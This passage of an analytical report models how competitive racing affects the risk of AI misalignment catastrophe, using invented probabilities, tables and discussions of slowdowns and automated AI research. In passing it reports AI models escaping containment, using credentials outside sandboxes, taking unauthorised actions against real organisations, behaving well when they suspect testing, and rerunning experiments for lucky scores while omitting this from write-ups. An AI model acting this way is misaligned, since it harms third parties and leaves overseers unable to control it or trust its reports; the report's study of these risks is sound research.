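To use the result from structural biology, imagine that the quality of safety work follows a bell curve and that a catastrophe happens if it falls below some minimum. A careful developer has a 10% chance of falling below it, so the minimum is 1.28 standard deviations below the careful average. If racing lowers quality by d standard deviations,

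risk = Φ(−1.28 + d)

where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point. With d = 0.4, the risk is 19%.

For vehicle inspections, imagine a 20% chance that a powerful AI system has a catastrophic fault, and safety tests that stop half of all such systems. The risk is again 10%. If competition makes testers pass a share f of the faulty systems they would have stopped,

risk = 10% + f × 10%

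The share f is about 1% for one more rival in New York and 50% for a new competitor in Chile.

| Borrowed result | Risk with racing | Racing penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Airline deregulation (no visible effect) | 10% | 0 points |
| New York inspections (f = 1%) | 10.1% | 0.1 points |
| Structural biology, human proteins (d = 0.2) | 14% | 4 points |
| Chilean inspections (f = 50%) | 15% | 5 points |
| Structural biology, compared with genomics groups (d = 0.4) | 19% | 9 points |
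| Structural biology, full gap (d = 0.7) | 28% | 18 points |

The results depend heavily on the invented numbers. If the chance of a fault were 50% and good tests stopped four faulty systems in five, the starting risk would still be 10%, but the Chilean effect would raise it to 30% instead of 15%. The increase is larger because the tests were stopping more faulty systems before competition weakened them.

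### Whether the effects carry over to AI

The biggest difference between these fields and AI is that their failures happen repeatedly. Rose points out that passengers, employees and insurers have strong reasons to watch an airline's safety and penalise it for spending too little. They can do this partly because accidents and incidents give them a record to judge by. New York audited every inspection station at least once in 2010 and revoked 66 licences. In structural biology, later teams replaced many poor structures with better ones and recovered most of the lost quality. Hill and Stein estimate that this repair work has cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971.

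A loss of control over AI may happen only once, and nobody could fine the developer or repair the damage afterwards. If this kind of feedback kept competing airlines safe, its absence should make the effect of racing larger in AI than in aviation. AI developers get some feedback from smaller failures, as when OpenAI paused training after its agents escaped. But smaller failures help only if they resemble the fatal one, and a misaligned system that behaved well until nobody could stop it would give no warning.

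Other differences suggest a smaller effect. A mechanic who passes a dirty car breathes almost none of the extra smoke, whereas the head of an AI company could die in the catastrophe. There is weak evidence in the Chilean study that this personal risk matters. Stations facing a new competitor also passed more cars on the safety part of the inspection, but Barahona and colleagues found no increase in traffic accidents. They suggest that drivers may learn about a fault even when the car passes, and then repair it or drive more carefully. Drivers had more reason to act on safety faults than on pollution because their own lives were at risk. An AI developer has the same reason to act only if it believes the danger is real and can tell which of its systems are unsafe.

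The lack of a second chance could also make AI developers either more or less careful than biologists. A developer who knew that nobody could correct a mistake might take more care than a biologist, who may publish a rough structure because somebody else can improve it later. But a developer may also take less care if they believe that losing this race means losing for good, whereas a biologist who comes second can start another project.

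None of these studies measures the effect of a coordinated slowdown. Chile's local monopolies are closer to a single AI project than to a coordinated slowdown, and the genomics groups worked alongside laboratories that were still competing. Competition shortened work on promising proteins by only a few months, while some proposals for slowing AI would add years. The studies also count ordinary faults, and nobody knows how a general decline in the quality of safety work would change the chance of a rare disaster.

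Racing therefore probably has a larger effect in AI than in aviation, where regulators and repeated accidents hold competitors back. It is much less clear whether the effect is larger than in structural biology, because that depends on how much AI developers' fear for their own lives makes up for the missing feedback.

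## How the penalty depends on the difficulty of alignment

Racing leaves less time for safety work, but that matters only if researchers would have used the extra time to solve alignment. The racing penalty is therefore largest when alignment is of intermediate difficulty. If the problem takes a few weeks, researchers can solve it even during a race. If it takes centuries, they will probably fail with or without a decade-long slowdown.

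### Solving alignment in time

Let F(t) be the probability that researchers solve alignment within t years of work. Assume that AI far beyond human ability causes a catastrophe if it arrives before they have solved the problem, and is safe if it arrives afterwards. The risk is then 1 − F(t), and

racing penalty = F(slow) − F(race)

where "slow" and "race" stand for the years of work available with and without a slowdown.

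In an invented example, a race allows half a year of work and a coordinated slowdown allows ten years. As long as the problem is unsolved, researchers have the same chance of solving it in every month. This gives an exponential distribution,

F(t) = 1 − e^(−t/m)

where m is the average time a solution takes.

| Average time to solve alignment | Risk with racing | Risk with a slowdown | Racing penalty |
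|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 years | 0.7% | 0.0% | 1 point |
| 3 years | 84.6% | 3.6% | 81 points |
| 100 years | 99.5% | 90.5% | 9 points |

An average of three years is close to the worst case, since the penalty peaks when m equals (10 − 0.5)/ln(10/0.5), or about 3.2 years. If the slowdown allowed only two years of work, the penalty would peak at 47 percentage points, when the average is 1.1 years. What counts as a moderately hard problem therefore depends on how much time a slowdown could provide.

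The 1-point penalty in the easy case also assumes that a racing developer spends its half-year on alignment. Alignment in this case takes an average of 0.1 years, or about five weeks, so a company that deployed its system after two weeks would face a 68% risk.

### Uncertainty about the difficulty

Nobody knows how long alignment will take. Someone who gives equal weight to the three averages in the table should expect a penalty of about 30 points. Other weights give very different results:

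| Weight on 0.1, 3 and 100 years | Risk with racing | Racing penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 33%, 33%, 33% | 62% | 30 points |
| 20%, 60%, 20% | 71% | 51 points |
| 45%, 10%, 45% | 54% | 12 points |
| 80%, 10%, 10% | 19% | 10 points |
| 10%, 10%, 80% | 88% | 15 points |

More than half of the penalty in every row comes from the three-year case. A person's estimate of the risk is therefore a poor guide to the penalty they should expect. The optimist in the fourth row puts the risk at 19% and the pessimist in the fifth puts it at 88%, but their penalties differ by only 5 points.

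Good and bad news about the difficulty of alignment can both make a slowdown look more valuable, because both can leave more weight on the middle case. Someone who started with equal weights would raise their estimate of the penalty from 30 points to 45 if they learned that alignment was definitely not easy, or to 41 if they learned that it was definitely not a hundred-year problem. Only ruling out the middle case would lower the estimate, to about 5 points.

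Many problems in science and engineering took several years to solve, so we would need a specific reason to think that alignment contains few such problems. The third row could be right if researchers notice each fault either within days or never. Time would then matter little after the first few weeks, and the penalty would be small even though the risk was high.

### Who expects what

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) sets out a similar range. In its optimistic scenarios, existing techniques are largely sufficient. These include reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings to shape a model's behaviour, and Constitutional AI, which relies largely on written principles instead. Racing would then add little to the risk of a misalignment catastrophe. In the intermediate scenarios, catastrophe is plausible, but a substantial scientific and engineering effort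 can prevent it. In the pessimistic scenarios, nobody can control a system much more capable than people, so nobody should build one.

Anthropic did not say how likely it thought each scenario was. It expected safety research to make the most difference in the intermediate scenarios, for the same reason that the racing penalty is largest there. It also described a "near-pessimistic" scenario, in which the right response might be to halt AI progress while researchers worked on safety.

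Amodei and Lifland both seem to be in the middle region, though Amodei expects much more from an extra year or two. Suppose, for illustration, that the average time to a solution is one year on an optimistic view and ten years on a pessimistic one. Compared with a slowdown that allows two years of work, the racing penalty is 47 points on the optimistic view and 13 on the pessimistic one. Compared with a ten-year slowdown, it is 61 and 58 points. The two views differ much more on how much a short slowdown would help than on how much a long one would.

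Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are much more pessimistic. Their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* calls for a global ban on advanced AI and on the computing infrastructure that supports it. Bostrom writes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) that they regard the arrival of superintelligence as almost certain doom and want a treaty of unlimited duration. But they seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, after genetic engineering has produced a team of exceptionally gifted people to help.

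On such a view, the racing penalty is small only when racing is compared with a short slowdown. If the average time to a solution is 100 years, a ten-year slowdown lowers the risk by 9 points, but 100 years of work would lower it by 63. People who think alignment is extremely hard can therefore consistently dismiss a brief pause as nearly useless and still campaign for a very long one. The penalty would be close to zero for any length of slowdown only if the problem had no solution. Even then, a permanent ban would prevent the catastrophe by stopping anyone from building the system.

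People's views on how difficult alignment is also affect what they think of individual companies. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, writes that Anthropic looks great to someone who thinks the problems are difficult but solvable with its approaches. If the problems are much harder than that, he thinks the outlook is grim for everyone. In that case, which company wins the race would matter less than whether any company finishes it.

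### Bostrom's timing model

Bostrom also links delay to risk, but he asks when people alive today should want someone to launch superintelligence. He compares the launch to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. He assumes that people have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence. With it, medicine could hold death rates at those of healthy 20-year-olds, giving a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the only options were to launch now or never, launching would lengthen the average life as long as the risk of catastrophe was below 97%, because a 3% chance of 1,400 years gives an expected 42 years, slightly more than 40.

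The comparison changes if waiting lets researchers lower the risk from AI, though people may die of other causes in the meantime. Bostrom finds that the best delay is usually a few years at most, unless the initial risk is very high and safety progress is slow. Both very fast and very slow safety progress favour an earlier launch.

A simplified version of his model shows why. With 40 years left on average, a person has about a 2.5% chance of dying in any year. Waiting is worthwhile as long as

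yearly fall in risk > 2.5% × (0.97 − current risk)

where the right side is the yearly chance of dying first, multiplied by what a launch would be worth to that person. The table starts from a 50% risk of catastrophe and compares the best delay with the racing penalty, again using half a year for the race and ten years for the slowdown.

| Share of the remaining risk removed each year | Best delay for people alive today | Racing penalty |
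|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1 year | 5 points |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 35 points |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 30 points |
| 2% | None | 9 points |

The racing penalty is again largest in the middle, although this calculation assumes that risk falls gradually, where the earlier one used a single solution. In the bottom row, people alive today would do best with an immediate launch, even though the ten-year slowdown would lower the risk by 9 points, because too many of them would die while waiting. The racing penalty measures only the effect of haste on risk, so a positive penalty doesn't by itself show that a slowdown is worthwhile.

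Bostrom's answer also depends on whose interests count. He considers only people who already exist. Someone who cared about all the people who might live in the future would accept much longer delays to reduce the risk of extinction, and Bostrom notes that his earlier work found that very long delays could be best for humanity as a whole if they lowered existential risk. In the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he advises readers not to fixate on the numbers and leaves to future work an analysis aimed at minimising existential risk.

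Real decision-makers would not know which row they were in. Bostrom therefore adds safety tests to a version of the model in which nobody knows the initial risk. A system's chance of failing a test equals its risk of causing a catastrophe. Such tests identify terrible systems well but are poor at comparing moderately dangerous ones. If the risk stayed the same between tests, a system with an 80% risk would pass three consecutive tests less than 1% of the time, while one with a 20% risk would pass them 51% of the time and one with a 10% risk 73% of the time.

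When developers can test a system, the best plan is to launch soon if it keeps passing and wait longer if it keeps failing. An agreement to slow down could work the same way, lasting longer if alignment turned out to be harder. Bostrom adds that testing is valuable only if the people in charge are willing to let the results change their decision. A developer in a race may be unwilling to do that.

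### Evidence from recent models

The incidents of summer 2026 are evidence against the scenarios in which alignment is easiest. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions affecting real people or organisations in nine of AISI's 43 test runs. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, and the safeguards used in general releases were off.

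Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes this incident and three others to poor operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic had described both problems in the system cards of earlier models and still released a model that had them, so a few weeks of work probably could not have fixed them. Alternatively, Anthropic may not have spent enough time on them, in which case the incidents are better evidence of its priorities than of the difficulty of alignment.

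Pessimists can point to the same events. The post *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, So8res [Soares] and Sabien, 2026), which marks the first anniversary of the book, recounts the incidents at OpenAI and AISI. But a problem that takes three years to solve would also produce incidents while people were working on it. The incidents are therefore much better evidence against the five-week case than evidence of whether the problem would take three years or a hundred.

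Newer models have behaved better. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports tests with a deliberately weakened sandbox, an enclosed environment meant to contain the model. Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5.

If better training caused this drop, Anthropic greatly reduced one kind of misbehaviour within months, which is some evidence that alignment is easy or moderately hard. But the newer model also suspects more often that it is being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes a disagreement between Anthropic and AISI about whether earlier improvements over Mythos 5 came from training or from awareness of the test. If they came from awareness, the models may have learned when to behave well without becoming better aligned.

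Test results are reliable, even if a model recognises every test, as long as it behaves the same way when it believes a situation is real. Cheema calls this property "evaluation invariance" and notes that Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which sets out how the model should behave, encourages it. If a model lacks this property, even a failure rate of zero could be compatible with alignment being very hard.

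Anthropic has raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment. Its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, published in September, rates the risk as "low rather than very low" because the incidents had made the company less certain. Mowshowitz tentatively agrees that the risk is still low for Mythos 5.2.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) from August supports the rating by arguing that severe misalignment affecting a model's behaviour in general is "very unlikely" to have gone unnoticed. It gives four reasons, each too weak to support that conclusion alone. Experience with earlier models and the company's alignment tests each make such misalignment "unlikely", while past experiments with adversarial training and a review of the actual training process each make it "somewhat unlikely". Together they could justify the stronger conclusion if they were independent, but a model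 that was good at hiding its goals could undermine several of them at once. The report acknowledges that models may have stronger covert abilities than Anthropic believes, that they may recognise tests more often than it believes, and that their abilities and tendencies may change suddenly as they grow.

METR reviewed this argument in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers thought the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models could not yet do enough damage, and they gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They found the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Their review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal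 version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions before publication.

If METR is right that today's models are safe because they are weak, the absence of a catastrophe is very little evidence about F(t). Anthropic warned in 2023 that its most pessimistic scenarios might look like optimistic ones until very powerful systems existed. METR's review shows that one of the most detailed safety arguments by an AI company cannot establish that alignment is easy, but the review is not evidence that alignment is hard.

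There is also no agreed way to measure the difficulty of alignment. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) writes that there are no settled methods for testing whether increasingly powerful AI might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training merely taught the models to do well on them. Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, wants companies and outside investigators to publish much more of their evidence so that other scientists can judge it.

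The recent evidence therefore justifies moving weight away from the easy case, but it barely helps in deciding how to divide that weight between the other two. In the example with equal weights, removing the easy case raised the penalty from 30 points to 45, whereas moving all of its weight to the hundred-year case would raise it only to about 33.

### When extra time doesn't help

Researchers can do some safety work only with advanced models, so a later year of work may be worth more than an earlier one, although we have counted all years equally so far. In 2023 Anthropic gave this need for advanced models as a major reason for its existence. It argued that many of the most serious problems might appear only in systems with nearly human abilities, and that some safety methods don't work on small models. If so, ten extra years of safety work with 2023 models might have been worth less than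 one year with 2026 models.

Bostrom builds this idea into a later version of his model. Safety research makes moderate progress before AGI exists, then very rapid progress for weeks or months once researchers can study the real system. Progress stays fast for about another year, returns to its old rate for several years, and then becomes very slow. For many parameter values, the best strategy is to reach AGI quickly and then pause briefly before deploying it widely. Racing could then do little harm before AGI but a great deal just after it, if competition prevented the pause.

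Adding researchers can make up for lost time only if they can work in parallel. Suppose that alignment takes three years on average and a race attracts ten times as many safety researchers as a slowdown would. If they could divide up all the work, they would do five years' worth in half a year, and the racing penalty would fall from 81 points to 15. If half the work had to be done in sequence, they would do only 0.9 years' worth in that time, and the penalty would be 70. Some safety work is clearly sequential, such as the slow laboratory trial on biological risks that Anthropic supported.

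Safety research also has to continue during a slowdown for the slowdown to lower the risk, because F(t) depends on years of research rather than calendar years. In the three-year case, if safety research ran at a tenth of its normal pace during a ten-year slowdown, only one year's worth would get done, and the penalty would be 13 points instead of 81. Bostrom warns that this could happen if badly designed rules replaced real safety work with paperwork.

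A pause could even raise the risk. If chips and algorithms kept improving while companies held back from building new models, development could leap ahead once the pause ended. Suppose the pause produced no useful research and the leap left only three months for safety work, where a race would have left six. The risk would be 92% with the pause and 85% with racing, so the penalty for racing would be minus 7 percentage points. Bostrom also worries that AI development could move to less careful developers or less cooperative countries. He adds that a pause that came too early could look pointless and make people less willing to pause again when it mattered.

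## Racing before and during automated AI research

The value of extra time also depends on how fast researchers work, which AI is already changing. During automated AI research, when AI systems do most of the work of building better AI systems, a month of delay could allow far more safety research than it would now, but racing for a month could also advance capabilities much further. Rushing at that stage may therefore add much more risk than rushing by the same amount a few years earlier.

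### The feedback loop

When AI speeds up AI research, the next model arrives sooner and speeds up research further. The extreme form of this feedback loop is full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and train their successors without human help.

Suppose each new generation of models takes 12 months of research at today's pace, and each generation doubles the speed of research. The first generation takes 12 months, the second 6, the third 3 and the fourth about six weeks. All four arrive within two years, instead of the four years they would take at a constant pace.

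Progress accelerates only if research speeds up by more than it gets harder:

time for the next generation = time for the last one × (growth in work needed ÷ growth in research speed)

In the example, the work needed stays the same while the speed doubles, so each generation takes half as long as the last. If the work needed doubled too, every generation would take 12 months, and if it tripled, progress would slow down. Developers also need computing power for experiments, and having AI write code faster doesn't by itself give them more chips. In its June 2026 report *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic considers a stall in progress possible but unlikely. It expects AI to take over much of the work while people keep choosing research directions and judging the results.

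### What six months of delay buys

A six-month delay today gives safety researchers time for six months of work. If AI made safety work ten times as fast, the same delay would allow as much work as 60 months, or five years, at today's pace. But if people had to check so much of the work that the overall gain was only twofold, it would allow 12 months' worth.

The gap between 60 and 12 follows from Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the parts of a process that don't speed up limit the pace of the whole. If people must do a share h of the work at their old pace, and AI does the rest k times as fast,

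overall speed-up = 1 / (h + (1 − h)/k)

If AI does its share of the research 10 times as fast as humans would (k = 10) and humans still do 44% of the work (h = 44%), the overall speed-up is twofold. Raising k to 100 would increase the speed-up only to 2.2. Keeping k at 10 and cutting the human share to 10% instead would increase it to 5.3, so six months would yield 32 research-months.

Anthropic has already met this limit in programming, where its staff cannot review code as fast as AI writes it.

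### When capabilities speed up more than safety

Capability research is often easier to hand over to AI because computers can check many of its results. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found faster progress on three measures, concentrated in programming and mathematics. It noted that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

In November 2026 METR tested models on tasks that require judgement. One task was to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Safety research needs similar skills, since it involves designing tests that would reveal hidden faults and judging whether arguments for a system's safety are sound.

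Computers can check some safety research too. Anthropic gave a team of Claude agents the problem of getting a weaker model to supervise a stronger one. The score was the share they closed of the gap between the weak model's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing power. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

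To see why an uneven speed-up matters, suppose that getting from the start of automated research to superintelligence takes five years of capability research at today's pace, and that AI makes this research ten times as fast. A racing developer then reaches superintelligence in six months. If AI also speeds up safety research tenfold, safety researchers can do 60 months' worth of work at today's pace in that time, as much as if AI had sped up neither kind of research. If AI only doubles their speed, they can do 12 months' worth.

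The table converts these amounts into risks by assuming, as in the earlier example, that alignment takes three years of research on average. It excludes safety research done before automation begins, except for the research that an early delay adds.

| Speed-up of safety work | Risk with racing | With a six-month delay now | With a six-month delay during automated research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenfold | 19% | 16% | 4% |
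| Twofold | 72% | 61% | 51% |

The late delay reduces the risk more than the early one in both rows, by 15 percentage points compared with 3 in the first and 20 compared with 11 in the second. The difference between the rows is larger still. When safety work lags behind, racing through the last stage is nearly four times as dangerous, and six months of delay offsets less than half of the added risk. Giving safety researchers the full 60 research-months at twofold speed would require extending the six months to two and a half years. The extra two years are at the top of the range that Amodei thinks could greatly reduce the risk, and much longer than the American lead over China.

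### How far automation has gone

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its main codebase, and a typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Thomas Kwa of METR argues that, under standard economic assumptions, the increase still implies that coding agents alone make individual researchers more than twice as productive.

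The company also gives each new model some code that trains a small AI and asks the model to make the code run faster. The best result was about a threefold speed-up in May 2025 and about 52-fold by April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up.

Research judgement has improved less clearly. Anthropic collected 129 moments when its researchers had gone off course and asked models to suggest a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how each session ended, rated the best model's suggestion above the researcher's actual step 64% of the time. In a separate set of moments when the researcher's step had been good, it rated the models' suggestions higher only about 20% of the time.

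Faster work inside a company matters for the race only if it produces better models sooner. METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were near 1.3 or 3, and that the estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes models from all developers. METR guesses that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If so, AI's contribution alone now lets Anthropic make in six months the capability progress that used to take about 11. Outsiders cannot check the evidence that Anthropic redacted, and METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations.

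Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, but he acknowledges that bottlenecks or mistaken estimates could prove this wrong.

A test by Epoch AI suggests the opposite. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of chip time each to invent a training method that would beat a strong existing one. They compared the results with a method that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. GPT-5.6 Sol's method, which apparently copied older techniques, achieved 15% of the human method's gain after an adjustment for slower training. Fable 5's method did not help. GPT-6 Astra, a newer model that had probably memorised the human method, scored higher but still fell short of it.

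Both of the original models reran nearly identical experiments until chance gave them a better score, even though their reasoning showed they recognised the problem. Fable 5's write-up barely mentioned the reruns and GPT-5.6 Sol's left them out, so researchers had to check everything. This behaviour is worse for safety research than for capability research, because a useless safety method may go unnoticed until it fails, while a useless training method soon shows up in a model's scores.

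METR's estimate and Epoch AI's result can both be right, because a company speeds up when AI does the programming and runs the experiments, even if people still have to supply the ideas. Epoch AI's test also covers only one invention, and AI developers have since released stronger models. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that these abilities are getting harder to measure, so it may be difficult to tell when AI can supply the ideas too.

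### AI 2027 and AI 2040

Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project have written two scenarios about racing and slowing down during automated AI research. In *AI 2027* (2025), automated research accelerates at a fictional American company whose Chinese rival is only months behind. The company finds evidence that its most capable AI is misaligned and has to decide whether to keep using it. In one ending, the company keeps racing and AI eventually wipes out humanity. In the other, it slows down and builds systems it can trust, but a small group of people gains enormous power. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by a co-author of the scenario, sums up the likely outcomes as "oligarchy or extinction".

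The company in the second ending has only its existing lead to work with. With a three-month lead, a company could do 6 months' worth of research at twice the normal speed, or 30 months' worth at ten times the normal speed.

The newer scenario, AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, replaces that unilateral slowdown with a coordinated one that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The scenario is a recommendation rather than a prediction. In it, the United States and China take joint control of the supply of AI chips, move existing chips to data centres that both can inspect, and set a ceiling on AI capabilities that they raise together. In the mid-2030s they stop raising the ceiling once AI systems are about as capable as the most brilliant people, and put those systems to work on alignment.

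Most of the research in this plan therefore happens when AI can help with it. A five-year pause yields 120 research-months if research runs twice as fast, and 600 if it runs ten times as fast.

The plan also limits how long the delay can last. Astral Codex Ten points to arms agreements that collapsed, including a nuclear deal with Iran that barely lasted two years. The scenario estimates that inspectors could find 98.5% of existing chips, and that a country hiding the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to build a dangerously powerful AI with them. Better chips and algorithms would eventually make secret projects easier. All of this suggests ending the delay within a decade or two.

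Scenarios cannot show that either choice would end this way, because their writers choose the endings. *AI 2040* also assumes that America makes only good decisions, although its authors tried to make other countries act in their own interests.

### Spending a small lead

Without an international agreement, a careful developer can pause without falling behind only for as long as its lead lasts. Suppose that lead is between 1 and 12 months. The developer can use each month only once, and the research-month example suggests saving them until AI can do most safety research. A company with a six-month lead might then pause for five months and still be one month ahead when it resumed. That pause would yield 10 research-months if AI doubled the speed of safety research, or 50 if AI made it ten times faster, compared with 5 if the company paused now.

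A company should sometimes stop sooner. If its lead is close to a year, it has time for both an early pause and a late one. If it could not safely use the models it would need for the research, it has to stop before building them. If its rivals advance mainly by stealing its models, slowing down shrinks its lead only a little, because the rivals slow down too.

Even a well-timed pause may leave the risk high. In the twofold case above, five months would lower it from 72% to 54%.

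Saving a lead for a later pause also takes unusual self-control. When capability research runs ten times as fast, each month of pause gives up ten months of progress at the earlier pace, so a company is most tempted to put off pausing when a pause would help most. It could also fail to notice that the time to pause has come. Mowshowitz quotes Cotra, who thinks that Anthropic has already reached the "dramatic acceleration" described in its own safety policy.

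However, the feedback loop could lengthen a lead. If the leader's AI speeds up research tenfold and a rival's weaker AI speeds it up only fivefold, the rival needs six months to do work that took the leader three.

### The pacing debate of 2026

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement warning that automated research could push capabilities beyond people's ability to understand or control them. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for a slowdown, but does not ask anyone to slow down yet. The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Mowshowitz reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes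 a growing consensus among developers that a slowdown may soon be necessary, but that slowing down alone would put any company at too great a disadvantage.

In September, Amodei argued that it was time to slow down. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation. He worried that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the entire internet. The first step of his plan was to give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, so they could check whether companies kept their promises.

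Amodei's November essay turned the plan into principles for legislation. According to Parekh (2026), in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, the law would require risk assessments and outside evaluators, and it would let testers block a model's internal training as well as its release. It would also make companies wait before using a much stronger model to improve the next one. Amodei still rejects stopping AI development altogether, partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first.

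The waiting period directly targets the feedback loop but may slow it only slightly. In the example with four generations, capability researchers who must wait can keep using the previous model and work at half the speed, so each wait delays them by only half its length. Anthropic's own 14-day wait would add three weeks over the four generations. The longest initial wait that Amodei proposes for the law, 90 days, would add four and a half months. As Parekh notes, Anthropic lets its safety and security staff use the new model during the wait. This may matter more than the delay, because it gives safety researchers better tools than capability researchers for a while.

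Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14 days absurdly short. He calculates that they would delay progress by only 84 days over six generations, even if no progress happened during the waits. He compares Anthropic to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour. He thinks a company that might destroy the world should stop, regardless of what its rivals do.

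Häggström's position, called "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness", divides people who agree about the danger. The blogger Scott Alexander has argued against it, and Mowshowitz and Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, have criticised Alexander's argument. Anthropic thinks a pause by one company would change which company leads but achieve little else. The new leader could be less careful, but a public stop might also persuade governments to act, and neither side can measure that effect.

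In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that a race between unregulated companies is dangerous but doubts that the industry should police itself, especially when the proposal comes from the company that is winning. His objection is about who sets the pace, so a law enforced by independent officials could answer it. Others oppose slowing down at all. Parekh writes that Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, dissented from the September essay, and that Washington's response was to call it a hoax.

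China's likely response is also in dispute. Goldstein, in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, thinks that China is unlikely to join a pause and that it has shown interest in safeguards largely to reduce the American advantage. *AI 2040* treats the same advantage as a reason for China to agree, since an enforced tie would be better for China than losing.

### Slowing down early or late

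The research-month example supports a late slowdown, but it leaves out work that AI cannot speed up. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei describes political institutions as very slow. Anthropic notes that earlier systems for verifying arms agreements took decades to build, and that greater intelligence can't make an election happen sooner. *AI 2040* relies on monitoring technology that would take one or two years to prepare. If capability research were running ten times as fast by then, two years of preparation would allow 20 years of progress at today's pace.

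A developer that saves its lead may also lose it before using it. Let p be the chance that the lead still exists when automated research arrives. If automation doubles the speed of research, a six-month lead would yield 12 research-months instead of 6, so waiting is better only if p is above 50%. If research becomes ten times faster, waiting is better if p is above 10%. A company that expects AI to help little with safety work, or that has a rival close behind, should therefore be more willing to slow down early.

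The main reply is that an early delay may be wasted. Amodei thinks the pause proposed in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of the time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. He compares studying their alignment to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. But he calls today's models an "almost endless gold mine of insight", so his argument about 2023 is not a reason to keep racing in 2026.

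Institutions can also prepare without a slowdown if they start early enough. Governments can write laws, train inspectors and test monitoring equipment while companies keep developing AI, which is roughly what *Pacing the Frontier* requested. But if Mowshowitz's extrapolation is right and full automation is less than a year away, there will not be time for one or two years of preparation unless companies slow down first.

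## Ways competition could lower the risk

There are several arguments that racing adds little to the risk of a misalignment catastrophe, or that the world would be more dangerous without it. Their strength depends heavily on which alternative racing is compared with.

### When the careful developer slows down alone

Anthropic defended dropping its promise to pause by arguing that if it paused, less careful developers would set the pace. A unilateral slowdown raises the risk only if it makes a rival with more dangerous AI more likely to win, and if the added risk from that rival outweighs the safety the slower developer gains.

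In an invented case, the leader's AI has a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe if the leader races and 20% if it takes more care. The rival's AI has a 40% chance either way. The rival wins 10% of the time if the leader races and 50% of the time if the leader slows down. The total risk is

racing: 0.9 × 30% + 0.1 × 40% = 31%

slowing alone: 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 40% = 30%

The leader has cut its own risk by a third, but the total falls by only 1 percentage point. Whether it falls at all depends on how likely the rival is to win after the slowdown. The total reaches 31% again if that chance is 55%, so slowing alone helps below 55% and does harm above it. A more dangerous rival lowers this limit:

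| Rival's risk | Total if the leader races | Total if the leader slows and the rival wins half the time | Slowing helps if the rival's chance of winning stays below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% | 25% | 100% |
| 40% | 31% | 30% | 55% |
| 60% | 33% | 40% | 33% |

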